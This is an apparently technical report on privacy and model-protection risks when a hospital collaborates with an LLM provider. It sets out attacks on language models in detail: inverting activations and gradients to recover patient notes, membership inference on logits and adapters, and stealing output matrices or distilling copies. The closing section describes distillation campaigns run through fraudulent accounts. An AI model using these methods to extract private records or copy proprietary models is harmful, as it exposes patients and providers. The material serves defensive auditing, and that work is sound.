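The main drawback of a deeper cut is the memory it needs. At two bytes per parameter, each layer of Llama-65B takes up about 1.6 gigabytes. The hospital's graphics card, which holds a 6-gigabyte model, could run three or four of these layers. A cut after layer 20 would need about 33 gigabytes. Moving it to layer 60 would raise that to about 98 gigabytes and lower token recovery by only 3.6 points.

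### Noise and zeroing

Adding random noise is the simplest defence, but it also raises the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about each next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. In Noorbakhsh and colleagues' test with Llama-2-7B on medical text, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced recovery from 85.1 to 68.7 per cent and raised perplexity from 17.3 to 21.4. At 0.5, recovery fell to 26.7 per cent, but perplexity rose to 4,222, which makes the model useless.

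The same amount of noise affects models differently because their activations differ in size. Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5 per cent of tokens from Llama-65B when the noise had a standard deviation of 1. A hospital should therefore state the noise relative to the typical size of the activations at its cut. Rounding the activations is no better, since their attack still worked well at 8 bits per number, and at 4 bits recovery dropped but so did the quality of the text.

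Another approach is to set part of each activation to zero. Zeroing the smallest numbers gives little protection. On Qwen3-30B, ActInv still recovered 96.7 per cent of patient messages when half the numbers were zeroed. PriPert, a defence by Fan, Wang and colleagues, instead zeroes the numbers whose removal it estimates would most mislead an attacker. With half zeroed, recovery fell to 44.1 per cent, but GPT-4o rated the accuracy and completeness of the answers at 2.58 out of 4, compared with 3.26 when PriPert zeroed only a tenth. PriPert also took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on the client's side, compared with 1.0 for plain zeroing.

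These results probably overstate PriPert's protection. ActInv compares vectors by the angle between them. The true activation has other values where PriPert has put zeros, and these increase the angle, so a wrong guess that is also zero there can score better. This contradicts the argument by Fan, Wang and colleagues that ActInv already adapts to the zeros because the angle ignores them. A better attacker would compare only the numbers that PriPert left in place. A vector of 4,096 numbers with half removed still contains 2,048 exact values, which may well be enough for a token-by-token search.

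### Permuted and rotated activations

A permutation puts the numbers in each vector into a secret order without changing them, so a protocol that accounts for the new order need not lose accuracy. *PermLLM* (2024) counts more than 2^117 possible orders for the attention scores alone. As late as December 2024, *CENTAUR* (2024) stated that no published work had broken permuted activations in this kind of model.

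The large number of possible orders gives little protection, because an attacker doesn't need to find the right one. It can run a candidate token through the first layers, sort the resulting numbers, and compare them with the sorted numbers it received. *PermLLM* acknowledges that an attacker could match sets of numbers this way but assumes that it would have to enumerate whole inputs, which takes exponential time. If the vectors arrive in token order, the attacker can work from left to right, as SipIt does, and the time grows only with the size of the vocabulary and the length of the text. *OSNIP* (2026), a later proposal for disguising a client's vectors, lists the vocabulary-matching attack on hidden states from Thomas and colleagues' *Hidden No More* (2025) among the attacks a server could use.

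*PermLLM* also protects the input by giving the permuted numbers to the user, who already knows the input, rather than to the provider. A hospital considering such a scheme should check who receives the permuted numbers before it considers how many possible orderings there are.

A secret rotation mixes the numbers in each vector, so sorting no longer works. But it preserves the length of every vector, and if the hospital uses the same rotation throughout a note, it also preserves the angles between vectors. The attacker can compute the lengths and angles for each candidate and compare them with those of the vectors it received. Using a new rotation for every token would hide the angles but not the lengths.

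### Learned compression

Noorbakhsh and colleagues' defence, published in June 2026, trains small modules called *privacy adapters*. After each of the hospital's four layers, an adapter compresses the activation into a much shorter vector, for example 256 numbers, and expands it again. Training alternates between a classifier, which learns to recover the tokens, and the adapters, which learn to prevent this while keeping the provider's next-token predictions accurate. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight given to privacy.

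On Llama-2-7B with medical text, a setting of 0.5 reduced the attacker's token recovery from 88.7 to 53.7 per cent, but it seriously reduced quality, raising perplexity from 25.9 to 60.1. The trade-off was better on Mistral-7B, where recovery fell from 87.1 to 60.8 per cent and perplexity hardly changed. The adapters added 5.6 to 8.4 per cent to the total delay. The defence is clearly better than noise in these tests, but the attacker still recovers more than half of the tokens on both models.

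It is unclear how well the method protects sensitive tokens. Noorbakhsh and colleagues report that at a setting of 0.9 the attacker recovers 54 to 58 per cent of sensitive tokens and 88 to 99 per cent of common ones. Yet their main results for Llama-2-7B give an overall recovery rate below 50 per cent at the same setting. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests.

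The method's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it seems. It limits the attacker's success by the mutual information between the activations and the prompt, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The only fixed limit on those bits is the size of the compressed vector. A vector of 256 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 4,096 bits, and identifying a Llama-2 token takes only about 15. The bound therefore rules out no attacks, and the evidence for the defence is the attacks it withstood.

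Those attacks did not include an exhaustive search. The adapters involve no randomness, and Noorbakhsh and colleagues assume that the provider knows their weights. The provider could therefore run every candidate token through the same layers and adapters and look for an exact match. This search should recover most of the text unless the adapters make different tokens produce practically identical activations. Principal component analysis, a simpler way to compress to 256 numbers, left recovery at 82.6 per cent in their tests, so shortening the vector is not enough to protect the text.

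### A test before going live

The hospital can run these attacks itself because they use only the layers before the cut, which it already has. It needs the provider's help only to measure answer quality.

1. Write a few hundred notes about invented patients in the hospital's usual style, with names, dates, record numbers and rare diagnoses in known places.
2. Choose every cut that the hospital's hardware can run. For each one, record exactly what the software would send, after any rounding, noise or other defence. For split fine-tuning, record several passes and the gradients too.
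3. Give the attacker everything the provider knows, including the weights and the code of the defence. Withhold only secrets that the provider really can't obtain, such as a random key.
4. Run a token-by-token search, a joint optimisation such as ActInv, and a classifier. Adapt the first two to the defence, and train the classifier from scratch on defended activations. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that adapters which merely add to the activations held the classifier they had trained against to about 50 per cent, while a new one recovered more than 85.
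5. Ask a language model to guess the same notes without the activations, to find out how much is predictable anyway.
6. For each cut, report the best attack's token recovery, the share of whole identifiers recovered, the score from guessing, the quality of the answers and the added delay.

The number of test notes matters when the results look good. If no attack recovers any of 300 independent identifiers, the true recovery rate could be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a hospital that sends 1,000 notes a day with 20 identifiers each could expose 200 identifiers a day. If the search recovers most of the text at every cut that is practical for the hospital, the hospital should treat sending activations as equivalent to sending the notes.

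## Measuring what training exchanges reveal about private data

A hospital can help train the provider's model by sending what its small model has learned from its records, rather than the records themselves. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, write that keeping data at its source "holds the promise of privacy preservation". To measure how much privacy this preserves, the hospital has to attack its own uploads, which may be logits, synthetic notes, gradients or adapters.

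Most of the tests use membership inference, in which the attacker scores each candidate record and flags it as a training record if the score is high enough. The *true-positive rate* is the share of training records flagged, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other records flagged. Suppose the provider has a list of 100,000 people, 100 of whom are in the hospital's training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 36 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 36 of them and 999 other people. With a stricter threshold, the same attack might flag 19 of them and 100 other people, so about one flag in six would be right.

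The figure to look for is the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Many papers emphasise the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random record outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but an attack that scores close to that can still identify a few patients with near certainty.

### Logits on a shared public dataset

FedMKT's exchange of logits on public texts resembles FedMD, an older scheme for classifiers. The best-developed attacks on exchanged logits target FedMD and similar schemes, so the evidence comes mostly from image data.

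Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, assume an honest-but-curious server that chooses the public data. They adapt the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which compares the client's model with reference models that did not train on the suspected record:

1. The server adds the suspected record to the public dataset and receives the client's prediction for it.
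2. If p is the probability that the client's model gives to the correct label, the server computes the score log(p / (1 − p)). It does the same for each reference model and fits a bell curve to their scores.
3. It flags the record if the client's score is far above that curve.

Suppose the reference models have a mean score of 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the client's model gives the correct label a probability of 95 per cent, its score is 2.94, more than four standard deviations above the mean. A model that had not trained on the record would score that high about once in 70,000 cases.

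The server needs reference models but doesn't know what the target client's data look like. Shi and colleagues have the server use other clients' models as references if those clients have similar data. Otherwise, the server distils 32 student models from the target client's logits. The students copy the general behaviour of the client's model but pick up little of its extra confidence on its training records.

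One test of the student-based attack used ten clients with similar data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Against the most exposed of three schemes, the attack had a true-positive rate of 35.8 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and 19.4 per cent at 0.1 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent was only 1.9 per cent, barely better than guessing. The client can reduce the leak by training for less time. In another test on CIFAR-10, cutting the passes over the private data from six to two per round lowered the true-positive rate from 15.4 to 8.1 per cent.

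A hospital could also check the public dataset against its own records and refuse to send logits for any match. Shi and colleagues tested this defence against the attack that uses other clients' models. Without the defence, that attack flagged about 20 to 22 per cent of training records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With the defence in place, the attacker could still flag 4.5 per cent by distilling a copy of the client's model from the remaining logits, or 4.2 per cent by querying slightly altered versions of the record.

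The same logits reveal what kinds of record the client holds. A classifier trained mostly on cats and trucks will give those classes too much probability even when the image shows a horse. The server therefore averages the client's predictions over a balanced set of public examples to estimate the client's mix of classes, which for the hospital might be diagnoses. In one scheme, when the clients had very uneven data, the largest error in any class's share averaged 16 percentage points, compared with 57 for a random guess. Shi and colleagues also use these estimates to decide which other clients can provide reference models.

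### The paired-logits attack

An attacker may be able to reconstruct private data from logits without having a suspected record to test. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, did this with face recognition, where each class is one person:

1. The server trains its own model on the public images.
2. It trains an inversion network that takes two predictions for a public image, one from the client's model and one from its own, and outputs the image.
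3. It works out which pair of predictions a private photo of the target person would produce. The client's model, which has trained on such photos, should be certain. The server's model should be much less so.
4. It gives this pair to the inversion network, which outputs a face.

For the third step, Takahashi and colleagues maximise p_client + p_server + αH, where the two probabilities are those of the target person, H is the entropy (spread) of the server's prediction, and α sets how much that spread counts. The solution sets the client's probability to 1 and the server's to

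e^(1/α) / (J − 1 + e^(1/α))

for J people. With 1,000 people and α = 0.2, the server's probability is about 13 per cent. No private photo or gradient goes into the calculation.

An attack counted as successful if the reconstructed face was closer to the average of that person's private photos than to anyone else's or to the average public image. With ten clients, the attack succeeded for 64 to 79 per cent of people under FedMD, depending on the dataset, and for 20 to 72 per cent under FedGEMS, a variant designed for a larger server model. The server's model in these tests was the same size as the clients', so the FedGEMS figures are not direct evidence about large and small models.

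The attacker also had other pictures of the same people, such as masked, blurred or younger faces. The method recovers a typical image of a class, not any particular photo. Similarly, a typical note for the class "heart failure" describes nobody in particular, unless only one patient has the diagnosis, in which case the note is that patient's.

Neither Takahashi and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested language models, which could be easier or harder to attack. A language model's logits contain over 100,000 numbers for each token, while a CIFAR-10 classifier gives ten for a whole image. A provider with a copy of the untuned small model can also subtract its logits from the hospital's and see exactly what the private training changed. But the provider needs the exact text of a note to test it for membership, and may not have it. A hospital using FedMKT should insist on a fixed public dataset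 that it has inspected, and should run LiRA against its own uploads, because the published rates vary too much between datasets to be applied to its own data.

### Synthetic notes and planted canaries

The hospital could send invented notes instead of logits, using a model tuned on real notes to write them. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured what such text reveals about the real records. They used *canaries*, artificial records that an auditor plants in the training data to know for certain which records the model saw.

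Researchers tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on film reviews or news articles and had it write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. For each tuned model, they prepared 1,000 test texts, called canaries, and included each in the training data with a probability of one half. The attacker saw only the synthetic texts, counted how often each word followed each other word, and used the counts to compute a canary's probability. The attacker then divided this by the average probability from four reference models. A high ratio suggested that the canary had been in the training data.

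With ordinary-looking canaries, the attack on synthetic text had an AUC of 0.74 on film reviews and 0.68 on news. An attacker with access to the tuned model's logits reached 0.91 and 0.99. The synthetic text therefore still leaked, but much less than the model did. Canaries repeated 16 times in the training data were about as exposed through the synthetic text as canaries that appeared once or twice were through the model. A chronically ill patient whose history recurs in dozens of notes would resemble the repeated canaries.

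The evidence of this leak was in small shifts in how often one word follows another, spread over the whole dataset, so searching the synthetic notes for copied sentences would not find it. About 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary had been in training, compared with 4.1 when it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case.

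An audit's result also depends on the choice of canary. Auditors of language models usually plant strange text because models memorise it best. But Meeus and colleagues found that very strange canaries hardly affect synthetic text, since a model asked for a film review is unlikely to write anything like them. An audit with random strings could therefore make unsafe synthetic data look safe. They recommend canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unlikely ending, which gave the best AUC on both datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, though, wholly ordinary canaries had the highest true-positive rate for film reviews (10.1 per cent) and wholly artificial ones had the highest for news (8.9 per cent). Each of those figures depends on about five false alarms, so the ranking may be due to chance. It seems safest to plant all three kinds.

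### Gradients

In some federated schemes, the data holder sends a gradient after each batch of records, and the provider uses it to update a shared model. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes older attacks on these gradients as starting with a random batch and adjusting it until its gradient matches the real one. *DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that recovers whole batches of text exactly. The attack assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the model's weights.

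If a layer multiplies its input vectors X (one row per token) by a weight matrix W, the gradient for W is

∇W = XᵀG

where G contains the error signals for the layer's outputs. Each column of ∇W is a weighted sum of the token vectors. Suppose the vectors have three numbers and the batch has two tokens. The columns then all lie in one plane, and so do the two token vectors. The vector of any other word would almost certainly lie outside it. The same reasoning works in d dimensions as long as the batch has fewer than d tokens:

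1. The attacker takes the gradient of the first attention layer and measures how far each vocabulary token's vector is from the space that its columns span. Tokens at a distance of almost zero were in the batch.
2. It joins these tokens into sentences from left to right. After adding a token, it runs the sentence through the first layer and checks the result against the gradient of the second attention layer.

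On GPT-2, with batches of eight short sentences, the attack recovered every word, while LAMP, a leading attack of the older kind, recovered 9 per cent. With batches of 128 sentences, the newer attack recovered at least 98 per cent of the words on Llama-2 7B, where d is 4,096, but at most 30 per cent on GPT-2, where d is 768. A larger model therefore exposes more text. If the hospital's model has d = 3,072, the attack could easily recover a batch of eight notes with 300 tokens each, but could not recover a batch of twenty.

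Larger batches are only a partial defence, because newer attacks target them. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences from tokens that fit the gradient, computes each candidate's gradient, and picks the few whose gradients add up to the observed one. In one test with four film reviews, DAGER reconstructed "lack of choreography" as "lack of money", while SOMP got the phrase right. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128, though it is not guaranteed to succeed. *TIGER* (2026), published three months later, also searches by the distance between token vectors and a subspace. Neither DAGER nor SOMP has been fully tested against differentially private training.

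### Adapters

FedCoLLM's clients upload LoRA adapters instead of gradients for the full model. *DAGER* reports that its attack still recovered 94 to 95 per cent of words from LoRA updates of rank 256. The gradient of a thin matrix has at most r independent directions, where r is the rank, so the attacker's test works only on batches with fewer than r tokens. At r = 16, the rank in the earlier example, even one note is usually too long, although an attacker could pool the updates of several matrices. A finished adapter is even harder to invert, because it combines many training steps on many notes.

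Membership inference doesn't have this limit. The provider attaches the adapter to its copy of the small model and computes, for a suspected note x,

log P_tuned(x) − log P_base(x)

The difference is usually positive for any letter in the hospital's house style, so the attacker also needs similar notes that were not in training, or reference models, to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Meeus and colleagues' results for an attacker with access to the tuned model apply here, because they tuned it with LoRA and anyone with the adapter and the base model can compute the same logits. The AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 is very high, but each canary appeared 12 times, and a note that appears once would be harder to detect.

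An attacker can also work from the weights alone. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes how an attacker can imitate the whole training process on its own data. The attacker saves the updates produced with and without certain records and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then applies the classifier to the real client's updates.

*Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on tuned models. In a study of clinical language models, models that generate text, like GPT-2, were more exposed than those that fill in missing words, like BERT, and larger models were more exposed than smaller ones. A provider that supplies the base model can also prepare it to leak. The PreCurious attack tunes the base model in advance so that it memorises the victim's records unusually well, and it works against LoRA. A hospital that gets its small model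 from the provider could tune a second copy from an independent source and compare how much each leaks.

### Secure aggregation

In the usual design of secure aggregation, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three hospitals have the updates 5, 2 and 4. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 9. They send:

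- 5 + 7 + 3 = 15
- 2 − 7 + 9 = 4
- 4 − 3 − 9 = −8

The sum is 11, the same as the sum of the original updates. Real protocols do this for every weight and use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each message on its own looks random. They also include a way to remove the masks of a hospital that drops out.

Summing the gradients of several hospitals can still reveal the text, because the result is the same as one gradient computed on all their notes together, and DAGER and SOMP were built to attack gradients of that kind. If five hospitals each send a gradient for two notes of 300 tokens, the total is 3,000 tokens, which is still below the limit of 3,072. The provider could recover all ten notes. The sum would not show which hospital each note came from, but their text would often identify it.

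If four of the five hospitals collude with the provider, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and obtain the fifth's. A malicious provider that controls enrolment might do the same by inventing four hospitals. If a hospital takes part in one round and misses the next, and the other updates hardly change, the provider can also estimate that hospital's update by subtracting the second sum from the first. A hospital should therefore ask how many independent organisations take part in each round, and who verifies that they exist.

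Secure aggregation doesn't suit every scheme. FedMKT's server picks the best client for each text, so it needs each client's logits separately. Hiding individual updates also makes poisoned ones harder to detect.

### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence an update, which secure aggregation doesn't do because it only limits who sees the update. The standard method is DP-SGD. At each training step, it computes a separate gradient for each record and scales it down if its length exceeds a limit C. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the weights. If C = 1, a gradient of length 4 is scaled to a quarter of its size, so an unusual record can't affect the model much more than a typical one. An accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss of all the steps and gives ε and δ for the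 whole run. If each record is a single note about a patient, protecting the patient requires limiting the combined gradient of all their notes.

The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Take S to be the set of outcomes for which the attacker says "this record was in the training data". The probability of S when the record was there is the true-positive rate, and the probability when it wasn't is the false-positive rate. The inequality therefore becomes

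true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and ignoring δ, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 298%, which is no limit |

At ε = 8 the inequality provides no guarantee at this point. Applying it with the two datasets swapped lowers the limit to 99.97 per cent, which is no more useful. The δ should be far below the false-positive rate, because at ε = 1 a δ of 0.001 would add 0.1 percentage points to the limit, raising it by more than a third.

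The bound holds for any attacker, including one who sees the weights after every step. It also covers anything the hospital later computes from the tuned model without going back to the records, such as logits on public texts or synthetic notes. One private training run can therefore protect all of these carriers, which none of the other defences does.

Noise may weaken an attack even when the privacy bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Shi and colleagues trained clients on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. A small amount of noise (ε above 10,000) cut the attack's true-positive rate, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, from 15.8 to 2.9 per cent, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 59.1 to 48.7 per cent. With enough noise to lower ε to 231, the attack was close to guessing, but accuracy fell to 21.3 per cent and the model was nearly useless. These were image classifiers with about 4,000 training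 examples each. Tuning a pretrained language model with DP-SGD may reduce accuracy less, but the hospital would have to measure that on its own task. Du and colleagues also cite work on language models in which differential privacy made identifying details harder to extract but did not prevent their extraction.

### Is distillation private "for free"?

A student model sees only the teacher's answers, never the private records, so people often infer that distillation by itself protects the records. There is some support for this. *Federated Learning on Virtual Heterogeneous Data with Local-global Distillation* (2023) uses a related technique, which condenses the private data into artificial examples, and reports that a membership attack on the resulting models did little better than guessing. The student-based attack by Shi and colleagues also relies on students losing most of the extra confidence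 that the teacher shows on its own training records.

Distilled students retain some information about their teacher's private training data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked students directly and concluded that distillation alone gives only limited privacy. Their attacks can succeed even if nobody queries the teacher about a private record, because training on that record also changes the teacher's answers to other questions. The attacks were strongest when the student's questions resembled the teacher's training data, or when the attacker could poison that data. Both conditions could arise in the hospital's case, because public medical texts resemble its notes and a provider that supplies synthetic training notes could poison them. The 4.5 per cent that Shi and colleagues' attacker achieved against a client that withheld its logits also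 came from a distilled copy.

The claim also applies only to people who see the student. In FedMKT, the hospital's small model is the teacher when knowledge moves to the large model, and the provider receives the small model's logits directly. Distillation may protect patients from the provider's other customers, who can only query the large model, but it does not hide the logits from the provider. The hospital can expect distillation to lower the risk, but it has to measure by how much, and it should not count on a guarantee unless the teacher was trained with differential privacy.

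### A canary audit of the hospital's model

The hospital can run this audit on its own server before it sends anything:

1. Start from the inventory of what the provider will receive, and add what it already has, such as the base model or the public texts.
2. Generate notes about 10,500 invented patients. Make some entirely ordinary, give some an ordinary beginning and an unlikely ending, and make some strange throughout. Choose 500 at random to plant, and keep the other 10,000 out of the training data. The large reserve is cheap, because the hospital only has to score those notes, and it makes low false-positive rates measurable. With 500 unused canaries, as in the experiments by Meeus and colleagues, a rate of 0.1 per cent would correspond to half a canary.
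3. Tune a copy of the small model on the real notes and the 500 canaries, with the settings planned for the real run. Tune four more copies without the canaries as references.
4. Produce whatever the provider would receive, and attack it. Use LiRA for logits, the word-pair method for synthetic notes, the before-and-after comparison for adapters, and gradient inversion if the scheme sends gradients. Test logits with and without the canaries in the public dataset.
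5. Set the threshold so that the attack flags 10 of the 10,000 unused canaries, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Count how many of the 500 planted ones it flags, separately for each kind.
6. Repeat the audit with eight notes for each invented patient, to represent patients with long records.

The result also gives a minimum value for ε. Rearranging the bound and ignoring δ gives

ε ≥ log(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

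If the attack flags 60 of the 500 planted canaries, the true-positive rate is 12 per cent and ε is at least log 120, or about 4.8, before allowing for sampling error. If the hospital had trained with a claimed ε of 1 per patient, the attack should have flagged one or two canaries on average, so flagging 60 would mean that the software or the privacy accounting was wrong.

A low count is weaker evidence, since a better attack might find more. After the audit, the hospital should delete the copy that contains the canaries and train the real model without them, because a model that advises on patients should not learn from invented cases with unlikely endings.

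## Limiting how much of the large model can be copied

Everything the provider sends to help with a patient also reveals something about the large model, and a hospital that stores it all may be able to build a substitute. The quality of that substitute depends on what the provider sends. Answers reveal only the model's behaviour, logits also reveal part of its weights, and an emulator usually contains original weights.

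### Answers

A customer can distil a model using only stored copies of its answers. The student model learns to answer as the original did, most reliably on questions like those in its training set.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found this to be a serious limit. They tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters thought the results about as good as ChatGPT. But the tuned models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover, they closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT. By that account, a hospital that asks only for discharge letters would get a small model that is good at discharge letters but little or no better at other tasks.

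More recent claims are less reassuring for providers. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reports that student models in its own research gained dangerous abilities in biology and cyber security even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. The company gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The claim is still plausible, because students now start from stronger base models and copiers now look for *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its answer. The answer "naloxone" gives a student only one word to learn from, but a trace that goes from slow breathing and pinpoint pupils to an opioid, and then to the antidote, shows a method that the student can use on other patients.

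Anthropic also states that the safeguards against misuse of Claude, its family of models, do not transfer to a student model distilled from it. Some cannot transfer because they are separate programs that check requests. A student may still inherit other traits of its teacher.

A large model's scores can help others copy it, even without any text to imitate. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a scoring guide, much as CrossLM's server uses a client's classifier. A contract that forbids training on the provider's text should therefore cover its scores too.

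### Logits

The model computes its logits by multiplying its last vector h by the output matrix W. The length of h, written d, is the model's *hidden width*. If the hospital collects the logit vectors from n steps and puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, then

Z = WH

where the columns of H are the n last vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Z is at most d however many steps the hospital collects.

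A toy model with d = 2 and four tokens could have (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1) as the rows of W. The last vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) then give the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5). A third vector, (1, −3), gives (1, −3, −2, 5), which is the second set of logits minus twice the first. Every later set of logits will also be a mixture of the first two, so someone who sees only logits can work out that the width is 2.

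The columns of Z also span the same space as the columns of W. The hospital can therefore compute WG, the output matrix multiplied by some unknown invertible matrix G. It can't determine G from logits alone, because WG applied to G⁻¹h gives the same result as W applied to h. Researchers describe this as recovering the final layer "up to a linear transformation".

Sending probabilities instead of logits doesn't help. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that step, and subtracting each vector's average from its entries removes that number. Rounding adds small errors, but the vectors still vary much less along the directions beyond the d-th than along the first d.

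Two teams used this argument against commercial models in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, up to a transformation, for less than 20 dollars in queries. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under 2,000 dollars. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

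Both teams reconstructed full distributions from an interface that returned only a few top probabilities and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. The cheapest version of the attack needs both features together, so preventing customers from combining them makes the attack much more expensive. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

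Collaborative decoding gives the hospital the full output distributions that those teams had to reconstruct. In edge-side fusion, the provider sends its whole distribution p_L at every step, and CoVEIL needs p_L in both modes. If the large model has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 151,643, and each answer is 256 tokens long, the hospital has 8,192 distributions after 32 answers and can see from the next answer that their rank has stopped growing. In FedMKT, a provider whose model has a width of 4,096 would reveal as much by sharing full logits on about 14 public texts of 300 tokens each.

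The output matrix in this example contains about 1.24 billion numbers, or 1.7 per cent of a 72-billion-parameter model, and can't answer questions on its own. But its width gives a rough idea of the model's size. The hospital can also convert each distribution back into the final vector from which the model computed it, up to the same transformation, which gives a student model a compact and very informative training target.

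The provider could send only its 100 highest probabilities at each step. Each step would then give the hospital 100 known values but add 8,192 unknowns (the numbers in that step's last vector), so collecting more steps would never yield enough equations. This works only if the hospital can't choose which tokens it sees or adjust their logits. The joint answer would probably be little worse, since the large model gives almost no probability to tokens outside its top 100. The hospital could still distil from the 100 values, which are better training material than plain text.

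### Emulators

Offsite-tuning protects the provider only to the extent that the full model with the returned adapter outperforms the tuned emulator. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the full model led by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA and 0.7 on SciQ.

The larger lead is weak evidence because the model could hardly do the test. OpenBookQA offers four options per question, so the tuned emulator did no better than guessing, and the full model with the adapter beat guessing by only 4 points. The lead almost vanished on a test where the model did well.

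The comparison also assumes that the hospital leaves the emulator frozen, but nothing enforces this once the provider has sent the file. A hospital that wanted a substitute for the large model could train every layer of the emulator on its own records, then improve it with answers from the provider's ordinary chat service. The gap remaining after this training is the one that protects the provider, and it could be smaller than the published gap.

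An accuracy gap also doesn't measure how many weights were copied. If the provider of an 80-layer model shares two layers from each end and every fifth layer of the middle, the hospital gets about 20 layers. These are all exact copies if the provider skips the optional distillation. The hospital also needs the output matrix to compute its training error, so it receives the exact matrix, which the logit attack recovers only up to a transformation.

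### Adapters that belong to the provider

Sometimes the provider's secret is an adapter. The provider might have tuned one for clinical coding over several years and now want to improve it on the hospital's records, without seeing the records or revealing the adapter. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three protocols for this kind of training. SAP splits the model and shows the data owner the adapted layers' activations. PrivTuner computes on encrypted data, and SecP-Tuning uses *secure multi-party computation*, in which two parties compute on numbers split between them into shares that are meaningless alone. PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning both show the data owner the logits for its own inputs.

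The attacker is a data owner that follows the protocol. It starts with an untrained adapter θ̂ of the same shape and adjusts it to minimise

Σ_t ‖g(X_t; θ̂) − o_t‖²

where X_t is the batch of inputs at step t, o_t is what the protocol revealed about them, and g computes the same values with the copied adapter. The base model is public, so the attacker can run g itself. An active version of the attack also slips public sentences into the batches as extra queries.

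On a film review test, the activations from SAP for one batch of 32 examples were enough to make a copy that agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. A copy made from the logits agreed on about 94 per cent, but only with the extra queries. The amount of data each method exposes helps to explain the difference. The adapter had about 131,000 weights. A batch of 32 reviews averaging 17 tokens produces about 557,000 activation values if every token's vector is visible, but only 64 logits, one for each of two classes per review.

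Xie and colleagues provide a baseline for the high agreement figures, a model that the data owner trained alone on its own examples. On three of the four tasks, this local model already agreed with the adapter on up to 92.2 per cent of inputs, so the attack on logits added little there. On the fourth and hardest task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the local model reached at most 72.4 per cent, while the stronger attack on each protocol reached 82.9 to 93.0 per cent. All the tests used RoBERTa-large, a classifier with a few hundred million parameters. The published attack also needs the base model's weights, so it doesn't transfer directly to an adapter on a closed large model.

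Their own protocol, VeilTune, keeps every training step inside secure multi-party computation and reveals only the finished adapter, to the provider. With inputs averaging 100 tokens, a training run took 126 hours over a simulated long-distance connection and required 20.5 terabytes of traffic per party. Clinical notes are longer and the hospital's model is several times larger than the one tested, so the time and traffic would be hard to justify. VeilTune also protects only training. If the hospital then sends questions to the tuned model, the hospital can use the answers to fit a copy.

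### Measuring a copy before signing

The comparison with a local model can also be used for the other carriers. Before agreeing to a scheme, the provider can tune an open model about the size of the hospital's on public medical text, then tune a second copy on everything the hospital would receive in a year, including any logits or emulator layers. The difference in performance between the two is a usable value for M_L, the model leakage in the formula for the whole problem. The provider should measure it on the hospital's task and on the other tasks it sells, because a student that does well only on discharge letters is much less of a threat than one that has also improved at programming.

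### The campaigns of 2026

The largest reported attempts to copy large models rely on answers and reasoning traces collected without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts to the companies using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

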